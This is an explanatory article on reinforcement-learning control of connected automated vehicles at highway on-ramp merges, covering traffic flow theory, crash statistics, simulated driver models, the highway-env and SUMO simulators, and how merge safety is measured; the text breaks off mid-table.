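# Highway on-ramp merging with connected automated vehicles and human drivers: reinforcement-learning control and how it is judged

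## Why highway merges jam, and what connected automated vehicles could change

An on-ramp merge is the stretch of road where vehicles from a side road join a highway. Two streams of traffic have to fit into the same lane, usually within a few hundred metres and often at speed. This is easy in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the merge is a common place for a queue to start. Once a queue forms, the road often lets fewer vehicles through than it did a few minutes earlier. Engineers have managed merges with traffic signals on the ramp since the 1960s. Newer research instead controls some of the vehicles themselves. It uses connected automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or roadside equipment, and trains them by trial and error in simulation to make room among human drivers.

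### One merge, seen from both lanes

*Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) distinguishes two main ramp layouts. A parallel ramp ends in an acceleration lane beside the highway, and drivers can cross over at any point along that lane. A taper ramp touches the highway only at its end, so drivers have one place to enter. The US Federal Highway Administration prefers the parallel type, though many taper ramps remain.

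A driver on the ramp has to gain speed and pick a gap in mainline traffic at the same time. The Colorado Driver Handbook, reprinted in Automotive Fleet's *Safety Tip* (2017), advises drivers to match the speed of freeway traffic and not to stop in the acceleration lane. The gap lies between a lead vehicle, which will be in front of the merging driver, and a lag vehicle, which will be behind. *Spatio-temporal cooperative control Method of Highway Ramp Merge Based on Vehicle-road Coordination* (2024) attributes many rear-end crashes and sideswipes at ramps to drivers who misjudge the size of the gap or enter it at the wrong speed.

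A driver who reaches the end of the merge lane without finding a gap has to stop, and merging from a standstill is much harder. A car that accelerates at 2.6 metres per second squared needs about ten seconds to reach 27 metres per second (97 km/h). In that time, a mainline car travelling at full speed closes in on it by about 140 metres, so the stopped driver needs a gap at least that long unless the mainline driver brakes.

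The mainline driver usually has priority and can hold speed, slow down or change lanes. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied recordings of real merges in China. They sorted the encounters into courteous ones, where the mainline driver slows and leaves room, and rude ones, where the mainline driver closes the gap and forces the ramp driver to try the next. In gap acceptance theory, the classical account of merging, the ramp driver enters once a gap exceeds some critical size. Wang and colleagues point out that drivers in congested traffic often make a forced merge instead, starting to edge across into a gap that is too small and counting on someone to give way.

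Vehicles merging in congested traffic have little space. At the on-ramp studied in *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021), merging vehicles in congestion averaged 2.5 metres per second, about 9 km/h. They had about 6 metres to the vehicle ahead in the target lane, 15 metres to the one behind, and 37 metres of acceleration lane left.

Drivers also attend to different things as the manoeuvre proceeds. In the rude encounters, Wang and colleagues found that only the merging car's own forward and sideways speed was statistically significant when its front wheel crossed the line. Its speed relative to the lead and lag vehicles became significant later, as the driver worked out who would yield. In the courteous encounters, speed relative to the lead vehicle was significant from the start. The data cover cars in congested traffic in one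 country, so the pattern may not carry over to fast, free-flowing merges.

### Flow, density and the capacity drop

Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road, and flow is the number that pass a point in an hour. Average speed connects them:

flow = density × speed

A lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 100 km/h carries 2,000 vehicles per hour. If the density rises to 60 vehicles per kilometre and the speed falls to 30 km/h, the lane carries only 1,800 vehicles per hour, although it holds three times as many vehicles. Flow peaks at a density between these two, and that peak flow is the lane's capacity.

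A bottleneck in free flow can carry around 2,300 vehicles per hour per lane, according to *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* (2013). Merges tend to carry less, and their capacity is better understood as a probability than as a fixed limit, because traffic may break down at a given flow on one day but not on another. In *Evaluating the Effect of Geometry and Control on Freeway Merge Bottleneck Capacity*, Asgharzadeh (2019) examined 17 US merge sites and defined capacity as the flow at which the chance of breakdown reaches 15 percent. At sites without ramp signals, capacity was 2,048 cars per hour per lane on three-lane highways, 1,959 on four-lane highways and 1,745 on five-lane highways. The length of the acceleration lane made no significant difference.

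When demand from the mainline and the ramp together exceeds the capacity of the road downstream, a queue forms. *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* (2013) describes how the flow leaving the queue then falls below that capacity, which is called the capacity drop. Suppose a lane can carry 2,100 vehicles per hour and 2,200 arrive. Without a drop, the queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour. With a 10 percent drop, the lane discharges only 1,890 vehicles an hour, so the queue grows by 310 an hour, about three times as fast, and does not begin to shrink until demand falls below 1,890.

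Field measurements vary a good deal. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) gathers results from many sites, among them these merges:

| Site | Year of study | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate 8, San Diego | 1990 | −0.4 to 1.1% |
| Several sites, Toronto | 1999 | 4 to 10% |
| US-169, Minneapolis | 2004 | 2 to 5% |
| Interstate 805, San Diego | 2005 | 8.3 to 17.3% |
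| Interstate 805, San Diego | 2007 | 5 to 18% |
| M6, United Kingdom | 2011 | 25% |
| US-169, Minneapolis | 2013 | 8 to 15% |

One San Diego merge showed practically no capacity drop. On a single Minneapolis highway, one study found a drop of 2 to 5 percent and another found 8 to 15 percent. A simulation that reproduces a particular capacity drop has therefore matched only one site at one time.

The usual explanation is that slow vehicles leave empty road in front of them. A ramp vehicle that enters below highway speed needs time to catch up, and an unused gap opens ahead of it in the meantime. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, identify a second source of gaps. They used drones to film two busy sections in Nanjing where entering and leaving traffic cross, and followed individual vehicles through the queue. Some drivers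 who had braked for a disturbance were late to speed up again when the car ahead did. Two such "hesitant" vehicles in one platoon lagged by 3.5 and 4.2 seconds beyond the normal reaction time. At 2,000 vehicles per hour, a vehicle passes every 1.8 seconds, so if nobody makes up a delay of that size, about two fewer vehicles get through. Lane changes and hard braking, both common at merges, often trigger this temporary hesitation.

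Merging speed itself affects highway flow. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) simulates a highway where vehicles from one ramp merged at a third of free-flow speed. Flow fell downstream of that ramp mainly because of the slow entries and the safe distances they required, not because of a queue at the merge. When vehicles entered at full speed, the drop disappeared once traffic had reached free flow. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) derives a compatible result algebraically. The loss depends on how much traffic arrives, what share of it comes from the ramp, the highway's cruising speed, and the speed and acceleration of the merging vehicles. The effect of heavier ramp flow on the drop is less settled. Han and colleagues cite the 2013 Minneapolis study in one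 place as evidence that higher ramp flows bring a larger drop, and in another as evidence that they bring a higher discharge.

### Merging crashes and a false statistic

Papers on automated merging often open with an impossible statistic, that the United States has nearly 300,000 merging crashes a year, 50,000 of them fatal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts every fatal crash in the country, and its *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* lists 37,654 of all kinds, in which 40,901 people died. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts deaths in 2024 at 39,254. The claim would also make one merging crash in six fatal, when the ratio for all police-reported crashes is about one in 163.

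Lin and colleagues attribute the figure to the US Department of Transportation, but their reference leads to a law firm's blog. Another law firm's page, Daniel Stark's *Merging Accidents*, also attributes the figure to the department. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) repeats the figure and cites a 2021 research paper. A few lines later, it states that about 1.7 percent of traffic deaths occur during lane changes or merges, which would be roughly 700 people a year. Neither *Z-Merge* nor the paper by Lin and colleagues cites a department document.

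The false figure may come from a real government study. *Lane Change/Merge Crashes* (Wang and Knipling, 1994), written for NHTSA, estimated that there were 244,000 police-reported lane-change and merge crashes in 1991, with 225 deaths and about 60,000 injuries. Someone may have mistaken the injuries for deaths and rounded loosely, which would give a number close to the false figure, but this is a guess.

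In 1991, lane-change and merging crashes made up 4 percent of all police-reported crashes and 0.5 percent of deaths, and about 83 percent of them caused only property damage. For 2023, NHTSA estimates that 556,309 vehicles were merging or changing lanes when they crashed, 838 of them in fatal crashes. The two years can't be compared to show a trend because the 2023 figure counts vehicles instead of crashes, leaves out crashes with more than two vehicles, and comes from a differently designed sample. Both years' figures also include ordinary lane changes on every kind of road, so neither is specific to on-ramps. The closest figure for ramps is 913 vehicles in fatal crashes on entrance and exit ramps in 2023, which includes vehicles leaving the highway. Wang and colleagues report nearly 30,000 highway merging collisions a year, citing an NHTSA summary of 2016 crashes. That number is possible,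 but it can't be checked against NHTSA's 2023 tables, which group merging with lane changing.

Merging crashes are frequent and mostly minor, but they still delay other drivers. Wang and Knipling estimated that lane-change and merging crashes caused about 9 percent of all crash-related delay.

### What a connected automated vehicle adds

A CAV can hold a chosen speed and spacing precisely, and it can follow without hesitating when the car ahead pulls away. It can also receive data about traffic beyond the range of its own sensors. Its designers can program it to give way when doing so delays it by a second or two but saves the vehicles around it more time than that, whereas human drivers give way only when they choose to.

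The first of these advantages depends on how the CAV is set up and which kind of vehicle it follows. *Coordinated Ramp Metering Considering the Dynamics of Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2024) derives the capacity of a road that CAVs share with human-driven vehicles. Capacity falls as the CAVs' time gap to the vehicle ahead grows, and manufacturers often let owners choose that gap. In the same model, a CAV can follow closely only behind another CAV. Behind a human-driven vehicle, it receives no data from the vehicle ahead and falls back on ordinary adaptive cruise control. If the two kinds mix at random, the share of vehicles that are CAVs following CAVs is the square of the penetration rate (the share of CAVs in traffic). That is 4 percent of vehicles at a penetration rate of 20 percent, and 25 percent of vehicles at a rate of 50 percent.

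A CAV on the mainline can help at a merge in three ways. The first is to open a gap. A vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, 2 metres per second slower than the one ahead, needs ten seconds and about 250 metres of road to add 20 metres to the gap between them. It therefore has to start well before the ramp, and the vehicles behind it slow too. Ibork and colleagues criticise methods that open gaps only inside the merging zone for causing congestion upstream.

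The CAV can instead move into the next lane away from the ramp to make room for the merging vehicle. Vehicles behind it then don't have to brake, provided the next lane has space. Otherwise, the disturbance moves to that lane. Ibork and colleagues warn of sudden manoeuvres and unsafe cut-ins when a method changes lanes without also managing the spacing.

The third way is for a CAV to slow gently upstream, so that the vehicles behind it reach the merge at a rate the merge can handle. Variable speed limits work on the same principle. *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* cites research in which giving traffic a stretch to speed up just before a bottleneck could raise the flow through it. Human drivers behind the CAV in the same lane have to slow down too, even if they don't know why.

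### Ramp metering and model predictive control

The established tool is the ramp meter, a traffic signal that releases vehicles onto the highway one or a few at a time. It breaks up platoons and holds back demand when the highway is close to capacity. In 2000 Minnesota switched off all 433 of its meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for eight weeks. Cambridge Systematics, the consultancy that ran the test, found that freeway capacity fell by 9 percent, travel times rose by 22 percent and crashes rose by 26 percent. The standard control rule, ALINEA, uses feedback from a detector in the road that measures occupancy, the fraction of time a vehicle is above it. When occupancy rises above a target, the signal lets fewer vehicles through. HERO, which operates in Australia, coordinates several ramps so that those upstream can hold vehicles back to relieve a bottleneck downstream. A meter controls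 when a vehicle leaves the ramp, but not which gap it takes or whether anyone on the mainline yields.

Model predictive control plans further ahead. The controller uses a traffic model to forecast a limited time window, searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first action, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. It can set a ramp signal or control a single vehicle's speed. *Coordinated Ramp Metering Considering the Dynamics of Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* identifies the mismatch between predicted and real traffic as the persistent obstacle to using this method for ramp metering. Lin and colleagues add that the repeated search may become too slow for real-time use when many vehicles are involved.

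### Reinforcement learning with one merging vehicle

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation before the drive. The controller tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Lin and colleagues built a simple example in which a single CAV, relying on its own sensors, approaches a one-lane highway on a taper ramp. The simulated drivers on the mainline follow a standard car-following formula.

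Every tenth of a second the vehicle receives an observation, in this case a list of eleven numbers: its own distance to the merging point, speed and acceleration, and the distance and speed of the two nearest mainline vehicles ahead of it and the two nearest behind. It responds with an action, an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 metres per second squared. The policy, here a small neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Whether the vehicle merges ahead of a given car or behind it results from these accelerations and is not programmed in advance.

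The reward is the score for each step. A completed merge adds 1, a collision subtracts 1 and a stop subtracts 0.5. A collision or a stop also ends the attempt. Smaller penalties apply during the attempt, for example when the vehicle behind has to brake or when the CAV's acceleration changes abruptly, which makes the ride jerky.

Training aims at the total reward of the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

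G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 60 steps (six seconds) is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and one that arrives after 90 steps is worth about 0.40. Discounting therefore favours merging promptly, even though no rule penalises delay.

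These numbers also determine how much collision risk is worth taking. Suppose the CAV can either speed up and finish the merge in 60 steps, with probability p of a collision at the end, or slow down and finish safely in 90. Ignoring the small penalties, speeding up has an expected return of 0.55 × (1 − 2p) and slowing down has 0.40, so speeding up is the better choice until p reaches about 13 percent. Hardly any driver would accept a one-in-eight chance of a crash to save three seconds, but doing so gives the higher expected return here because the penalty for a collision is exactly as large as the reward for a successful merge. In the researchers' tests, the trained policy had no collisions in roughly 19,000 simulated merges when the penalty for a jerky ride was small or absent, but collisions appeared when they raised that penalty.

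To choose well at one moment, the controller needs an estimate of everything that will follow. A value function supplies it. The version that Lin and colleagues use, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting according to the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it obeys a simple relation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the Q-value of the best action in the next situation)

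where the right-hand side is an average if chance affects what comes next. At first the estimates are poor and the two sides disagree. After each batch of experience, training adjusts the network that makes the estimates, the critic, to shrink the disagreement, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly. A little random noise in the actions makes the vehicle try things it would otherwise pass over. Early in training the simulated CAV often stopped or crashed, and over 1.5 million steps it did so less and less.

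On a real highway, a CAV cannot observe everything that matters to its decisions, a condition called partial observability. Lin and colleagues limit their CAV's view to 200 metres, and when it detects fewer than four neighbours, they place imaginary vehicles at the edge of that range as a precaution. Drivers' intentions are harder to account for, because two mainline cars can have the same position and speed while one driver is about to brake and the other is about to close up. The problem is worse when several vehicles learn at once, since each must also predict what the others will do. Ibork and colleagues reduce it with a roadside unit, which collects traffic data and sends it to vehicles by radio. Their CAVs receive queue lengths and the average speed and density of the ramp, the merging zone and the stretch before it, but they still have to infer what the nearest human driver will do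 next from how that car moves.

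## Simulated roads and simulated human drivers

Lin and colleagues trained their CAV for 1.5 million steps, and a formula controlled every mainline car it met, as is usual in such training. The choice of formula matters because the policy adapts to how the other cars behave. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in works and the policy learns to do it. The same behavior could cause crashes among real drivers, some of whom close the gap.

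Research on merging often uses two formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration within its lane, and MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", determines when the car changes lanes.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM computes acceleration from a car's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive while the gap shrinks. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give the formula with an adjustable exponent, usually 4:

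acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv/(2√(ab))

Five parameters describe the driver: the desired speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the time gap T the driver wants to keep, and the gap s₀ in standing traffic. The last four, together with the current speeds, determine s*, the gap the driver wants at that moment. On an empty road the last term in the brackets disappears, and acceleration falls smoothly from a at standstill to zero at v₀. As the actual gap s closes, the last term grows with the square of s*/s, so for a given s*, halving the gap quadruples the term.

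Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, gave their simulated human drivers a = 1.0 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², T = 1.2 s, s₀ = 2 m and v₀ = 30 m/s. Suppose one of these drivers is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car enters from the ramp 30 metres ahead at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so s* = 2 + 25 × 1.2 = 32 metres, and

acceleration = 1.0 × [1 − (25/30)⁴ − (32/30)²] = 1 − 0.48 − 1.14 ≈ −0.6 m/s²

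This is little more than lifting off the accelerator. With a gap of 15 metres, the last term rises to 4.55 and the driver brakes hard, at about 4.0 m/s². A slower merging car has an even larger effect. If it enters at 20 m/s, the closing speed adds 51 metres to s*.

| Merging car's speed | Gap to the driver behind | That driver's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 30 m | −0.6 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 15 m | −4.0 m/s² |
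| 20 m/s | 40 m | −3.8 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | −7.1 m/s² |

Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact to the very small gaps that cut-ins create. If the reward penalises braking by the car behind, a learned merging policy will therefore avoid gaps that real drivers would tolerate. IDM is also collision-free because it brakes as hard as it must in an emergency, so a simulated driver can avoid a crash after a cut-in that a slower or less attentive driver would have hit.

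The evidence for IDM concerns jams more than merges. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) reproduced the kinds of congestion seen on several German freeways, but only qualitatively and with a single-lane model. It represented each bottleneck by changing one parameter of the drivers nearby, so no simulated car had to merge. Treiber and Kesting later simulated a freeway with on-ramps and again reproduced the right types of jam, though the stop-and-go waves were too short.

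### MOBIL and the end of the ramp

MOBIL uses the acceleration formula to compare a driver's present lane with the one alongside. A tilde marks the acceleration each car would have after the change. The driver considering the move is c, the new follower is n and the old follower is o. A lane change has to pass a safety test,

ã_n ≥ −b_safe

and an incentive test,

(ã_c − a_c) + p[(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

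The safety test limits how hard the new follower must brake. Pan and colleagues set that limit, b_safe, at 4.0 m/s². In the example above, the car entering 30 metres ahead passes easily, but the one entering 15 metres ahead just fails because the follower's unrounded acceleration is −4.03 m/s². *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) points out that this test rules out crashes caused by lane changes as long as the car-following formula is itself crash-free.

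The incentive test adds the acceleration that the driver changing lanes gains or loses to the gains or losses of the two followers, weighted by the politeness factor p. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) interprets positive values of p as altruism, zero as egoism and negative values as aggression. The threshold Δa_th, which Pan and colleagues set to 0.3 m/s² in their simulation, prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

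Neither test accounts for where the ramp ends. For example, a ramp driver at 25 m/s with an empty lane ahead could merge 40 metres behind one mainline car and 30 metres in front of another, all at the same speed. Staying on the ramp allows an acceleration of +0.52 m/s², while merging would mean −0.12 m/s². With p at 0.2, the new follower's loss of acceleration brings the total to −0.83 m/s², far below the threshold. The driver therefore stays on the ramp, regardless of how much of it is left.

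A simulator can supply the missing information by placing a stationary obstacle where the lane ends, which IDM treats as a stopped car. In the same example, the incentive test then favours merging from about 270 metres before the obstacle. A driver who finds no safe gap in that distance stops. highway-env, one of the two simulators described below, has a routine that makes a car stopped in the wrong lane try reversing. Treiber and Kesting left out the planning stages of a lane change to keep the model simple, but at a merge those stages include matching speed and choosing a gap well before the lane ends.

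### highway-env and SUMO

highway-env is a small open-source simulator for training driving policies. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), from the German Aerospace Center, is a larger simulator that can model whole road networks. The settings below come from the documentation of each, and researchers can change most of them.

| | highway-env, merge task | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1/15 second, with one policy decision a second | 1 second |
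| Car-following by human-driven vehicles | IDM | Krauss model, with IDM as an option |
| Lane changes | MOBIL | LC2013, with no MOBIL option |
| Collision | Subtracts 1 from the reward | Moves the rear vehicle to the next stretch of its route |

Two studies can both use IDM and simulate very different drivers. highway-env's *Behavior* gives the default driver a standing distance of 10 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a comfortable acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 5 m/s². If this driver is travelling at 25 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, and a car enters 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the driver brakes at about 4 to 6 m/s², depending on whether the distance is measured between the cars' bumpers or their centres. Pan and colleagues' driver would brake at 0.6 m/s² for the same car. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*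 (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) used the highway-env defaults.

SUMO's own lane-change model, LC2013, covers some of what MOBIL omits. SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* lists four reasons for a lane change, which are to follow the route, to let another vehicle in, to gain speed and to keep right. SUMO's drivers therefore prepare for the end of a ramp and make room for others. They may make too much room, since SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* sets willingness to cooperate to 1.0 by default, the maximum. According to the same page, IDM with default settings makes SUMO's drivers very conservative about the gaps they accept. Pan and colleagues report using MOBIL in SUMO, but SUMO has no MOBIL option, so they either programmed it separately or used one of SUMO's own models.

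In SUMO, the time step also sets a minimum reaction time for drivers. Vehicles choose their speeds from the traffic as it stood one step earlier, so at the default step of one second, a driver takes at least a second to respond. A car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres in that time. If a researcher shortens the step to a tenth of a second to control the CAVs more finely, every human driver also gets near-instant reactions, unless the researcher separately sets how often drivers make decisions.

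Collision counts from the two simulators are hard to compare. SUMO's *Safety* explains that the program registers a collision when a vehicle's gap falls below its minimum standing gap, 2.5 metres by default, even if the vehicles never touch. It then "teleports" the rear vehicle further along its route, so the collision doesn't block traffic and barely affects average travel times. SUMO also teleports vehicles that have stood at the front of a queue for 300 seconds. It can therefore remove a ramp car that never finds a gap, and a researcher looking only at traffic flow could mistake this for a successful merge.

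SUMO's safety settings can also hide a policy's mistakes. By default, SUMO caps a commanded speed at the safe speed that its car-following model calculates, so a policy can command reckless acceleration and hardly ever crash into the car ahead. Changing the "speed mode" from the default 31 to 96 removes this cap. Human-driven vehicles, which receive no commands, keep their own safety rules in either mode and still brake for a reckless CAV. The default lane-change mode also helps the CAV, because surrounding vehicles adjust their speed to accommodate its lane change. A collision rate from SUMO is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report both the speed mode and the lane-change mode.

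### Giving drivers different styles

Researchers usually create cautious and aggressive drivers by changing the numbers in the formula. Treiber and Kesting associate a higher value of a with agility, a higher value of b with late braking and a shorter T with close following. T matters most when a car cuts in at equal speed. Pan and colleagues' driver, with T at 1.2 seconds, brakes at 4.0 m/s² for a car 15 metres ahead. That driver would brake at 1.6 m/s² with T at 0.8 seconds, and at 7.3 m/s² with T at 1.6 seconds. The driver with the shortest T brakes least because 15 metres is closer to its preferred gap.

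Other adjustments barely change how the simulated driver behaves. highway-env can draw the IDM exponent at random between 3.5 and 4.5, but for its default driver at 25 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, the whole range changes acceleration by less than 0.3 m/s². The simulator also offers ready-made aggressive and defensive vehicles.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, defined three styles of IDM driver in SUMO:

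| Style | Imperfection (sigma) | Minimum standing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.8 | 1.6 m |
| Normal | 0.5 | 2.0 m |
| Cautious | 0.25 | 2.6 m |

SUMO's documentation lists sigma, which adds random imperfection to driving, as a parameter of the Krauss model and two others, but not of IDM. If sigma had no effect, the aggressive and cautious styles differed only in their standing gap. At 25 m/s with SUMO's default time gap of 1 second, the desired gap to the car ahead would be 26.6 metres for an aggressive driver and 27.6 metres for a cautious one, so both would drive in practically the same way.

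### What the formulas leave out

In the real merges that Wang and colleagues recorded in China, the two drivers tested each other and adjusted. An IDM driver responds only to the car ahead in its own lane, so it does not brake or close the gap in response to a merging car until that car counts as the one ahead. MOBIL's politeness factor weighs other drivers' losses, but its value stays the same whether or not they give way.

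Standard IDM drivers also do not misjudge distances or lose attention. The formula does not reproduce hesitant drivers like those Han and colleagues filmed in Nanjing, who pulled away several seconds late. A simulation without such drivers may understate the capacity drop, and therefore the benefit of CAVs that follow promptly.

The simulated drivers also treat a CAV like any other car. When a highway-env driver estimates how another vehicle would respond to a lane change, it applies IDM to that vehicle, even if a learned policy is driving. The simulated drivers don't leave extra space around a CAV or exploit its caution, as real drivers might.

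Predicting traffic is artificially easy when the controller uses the same formulas that the simulator uses to move the vehicles. Chen and colleagues check whether the CAVs' actions are safe by predicting the human-driven vehicles with IDM and MOBIL, which the simulator also uses to move them. The only difference is 5 percent random noise in acceleration and steering. Chen and colleagues also assume that human-driven vehicles never collide with one another.

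Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HCOMC*, criticise earlier merging studies for assuming that human drivers follow a model exactly and for making them too cooperative. Their controller plans by optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Their simulated drivers are more fallible because each one applies IDM to an estimated gap and closing speed, both out of date by the driver's reaction time.

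SUMO includes a model of this kind, the Extended Intelligent Driver Model. By default, its drivers take up to half a second to react, but they react sooner in critical situations. They misjudge the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead, and these errors persist for around ten seconds instead of averaging out. A setting called coolness reduces their overreaction to cut-ins.

Simulated drivers can also be far more dangerous than real ones. With no CAVs and 900 vehicles entering per hour, Pan and colleagues report that 10.5 percent of merges ended in conflict, a figure they also call a collision rate. A fifth of the vehicles came from the ramp, so there were about 19 conflicts an hour on a two-lane highway at roughly a quarter of its capacity. If these were collisions, that one ramp would produce 30,000 in about nine weeks, the number cited earlier for highway merging collisions in the whole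 United States in a year. Almost any controller will look like a large improvement over such a dangerous baseline.

### Recorded drivers and uncertain predictions

Researchers can check the formulas against recordings of real traffic. The best known are NGSIM, which the US government gathered with roadside cameras, and highD and exiD, which German researchers filmed from drones. The highD recordings cover open stretches of motorway, and exiD covers entrances and exits. Researchers can replay the recorded cars around a CAV, but a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the CAV does, so it cannot yield in response. They can instead fit a formula to the recordings, so that the simulated cars respond to the CAV.

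A single set of parameters describes a driver poorly. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022) fitted the IDM and MOBIL parameters to observed behaviour separately for different kinds of lane change, minimising the squared error. For "fold-down" changes, in which a driver returns to the slower lane, the best-fitting time gap was four times as long as for the other kind, the preferred acceleration was twice as high, and the preferred braking was half as strong. At 25 m/s, quadrupling a time gap of 1.2 seconds would increase the desired gap from 32 to 122 metres. Merging is a different manoeuvre, so parameters fitted to ordinary motorway driving may not suit it.

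Chen and colleagues relied less on NGSIM. They used its lowest speeds, along with official speed recommendations, to choose the range over which their reward scores speed, and left the simulated human drivers at the simulator's default settings.

Cheng and colleagues instead train the policy to allow for errors in its own predictions. For each human-driven vehicle nearby, a network estimates the probabilities of five actions: holding speed, accelerating, decelerating, and changing lanes to the left or right. The planner then calculates the entropy of those probabilities,

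H = −Σ p ln p

which is zero when the network is certain and about 1.6 when it considers all five actions equally likely. It averages the entropies of the surrounding vehicles, with more weight on the closer ones, to get a single number ε. During training, the critic's target is no longer the value expected under the prediction. It is the lowest expected value under any set of probabilities that differs from the prediction by at most ε:

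target = r + γ × (lowest expected value within ε of the prediction)

Suppose one vehicle is nearby, and the network gives it a 90 percent chance of holding its speed and a 2.5 percent chance of taking each other action. The entropy is 0.46, so the calculation may move 46 percentage points of probability to the worst action. If that action is worth −10 to the CAV and all the others are worth +10, the expected value drops from 9.5 to about 0.2. The implementation only samples the possibilities, so the actual drop may be smaller, but the policy still learns to keep clear of vehicles whose actions are hard to predict.

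Entropy measures how undecided the network is, not how often it is wrong, so a confident mistake produces a small ε and little caution. Cheng and colleagues' bound on the error assumes that the true probabilities lie within ε of the predicted ones, but the entropy formula does not guarantee this.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the planner finished every run without a collision on roads with two, three and four lanes. Two learned controllers that treated predictions as certain succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of runs. A rule-based car-following controller also completed every run safely, but the planner was better on comfort and speed. The root-mean-square acceleration of the CAVs was 0.14 with the planner and 0.55 with the rule-based controller on the two-lane road, and 0.57 and 0.62 on the four-lane road. The planner's travel times were the same as the rule-based controller's on two lanes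 and 9 to 16 percent shorter on the wider roads. When the team kept the predictions but removed the allowance for uncertainty, the CAVs still drove faster than without predictions, but fewer arrived safely and the ride became rougher.

In traffic with mostly aggressive drivers, the planner was slower than both the rule-based controller and a standard learned one. None of the test roads had a ramp, and all the human drivers were simulated with IDM, so the planner has not been tested with uncertainty about whether a person will let someone merge.

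## How safety, comfort and efficiency are measured

Choosing between a cautious controller, such as Cheng and colleagues' planner, and a faster one means weighing travel time against crash risk, so both need sound measures. Most studies of merging controllers report on safety, comfort and efficiency but define them differently, and under some definitions a controller can score well while traffic gets worse.

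### Collision rates

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of opportunities to collide, which researchers define differently. Ibork and colleagues report the share of CAVs that collide with another vehicle during a simulation. Pan and colleagues report the share of merges that end in conflict, and Cheng and colleagues report the share of runs that end safely.

Suppose 100 vehicles pass through a merge in each run, 20 of them from the ramp, and each ramp vehicle has a 1 percent chance of hitting one other car. The same traffic then has three very different collision rates:

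| Collision rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per merge | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Per vehicle | 20 merges × 1% × 2 vehicles ÷ 100 vehicles | 0.4% |
| Per run | 1 − 0.99²⁰ | 18% |

Doubling the length of the run would raise the per-run rate to 33 percent without making the road any more dangerous.

In *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained CAVs to pass through places where a road loses lanes. They report "safety-critical events", a category that combines collisions, emergency braking, very short distances and low TTC. This number could fall just because there were fewer close approaches, even if there were as many crashes as before. They also turned on SUMO's safety mode for human-driven vehicles so that crashes between those vehicles would not bias the comparison. That makes it easier to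 attribute the remaining events to the controller, but the total no longer describes the safety of the whole road.

### Measures of near-collisions

A collision count leaves out every close call. Researchers therefore also use surrogate safety measures, which score how close two vehicles came to colliding. Two common ones depend on the closing speed:

TTC = gap / closing speed

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

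Required deceleration is the lowest constant braking rate that would slow the follower to the speed of the vehicle ahead before the gap closes. Suppose a car at 25 m/s is 20 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so TTC is 4 seconds and the required deceleration is 5²/(2 × 20), or 0.625 m/s², which is gentle braking. This calculation assumes that the driver brakes at once. After a one-second delay, only 15 metres remain and the required deceleration rises to 0.83 m/s².

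Now suppose the car is only 3 metres behind, and both vehicles are doing 25 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so TTC is undefined and the required deceleration is zero, just as they would be with a gap of 300 metres. Time headway does register the danger:

| Follower travelling at 25 m/s | TTC | Required deceleration | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
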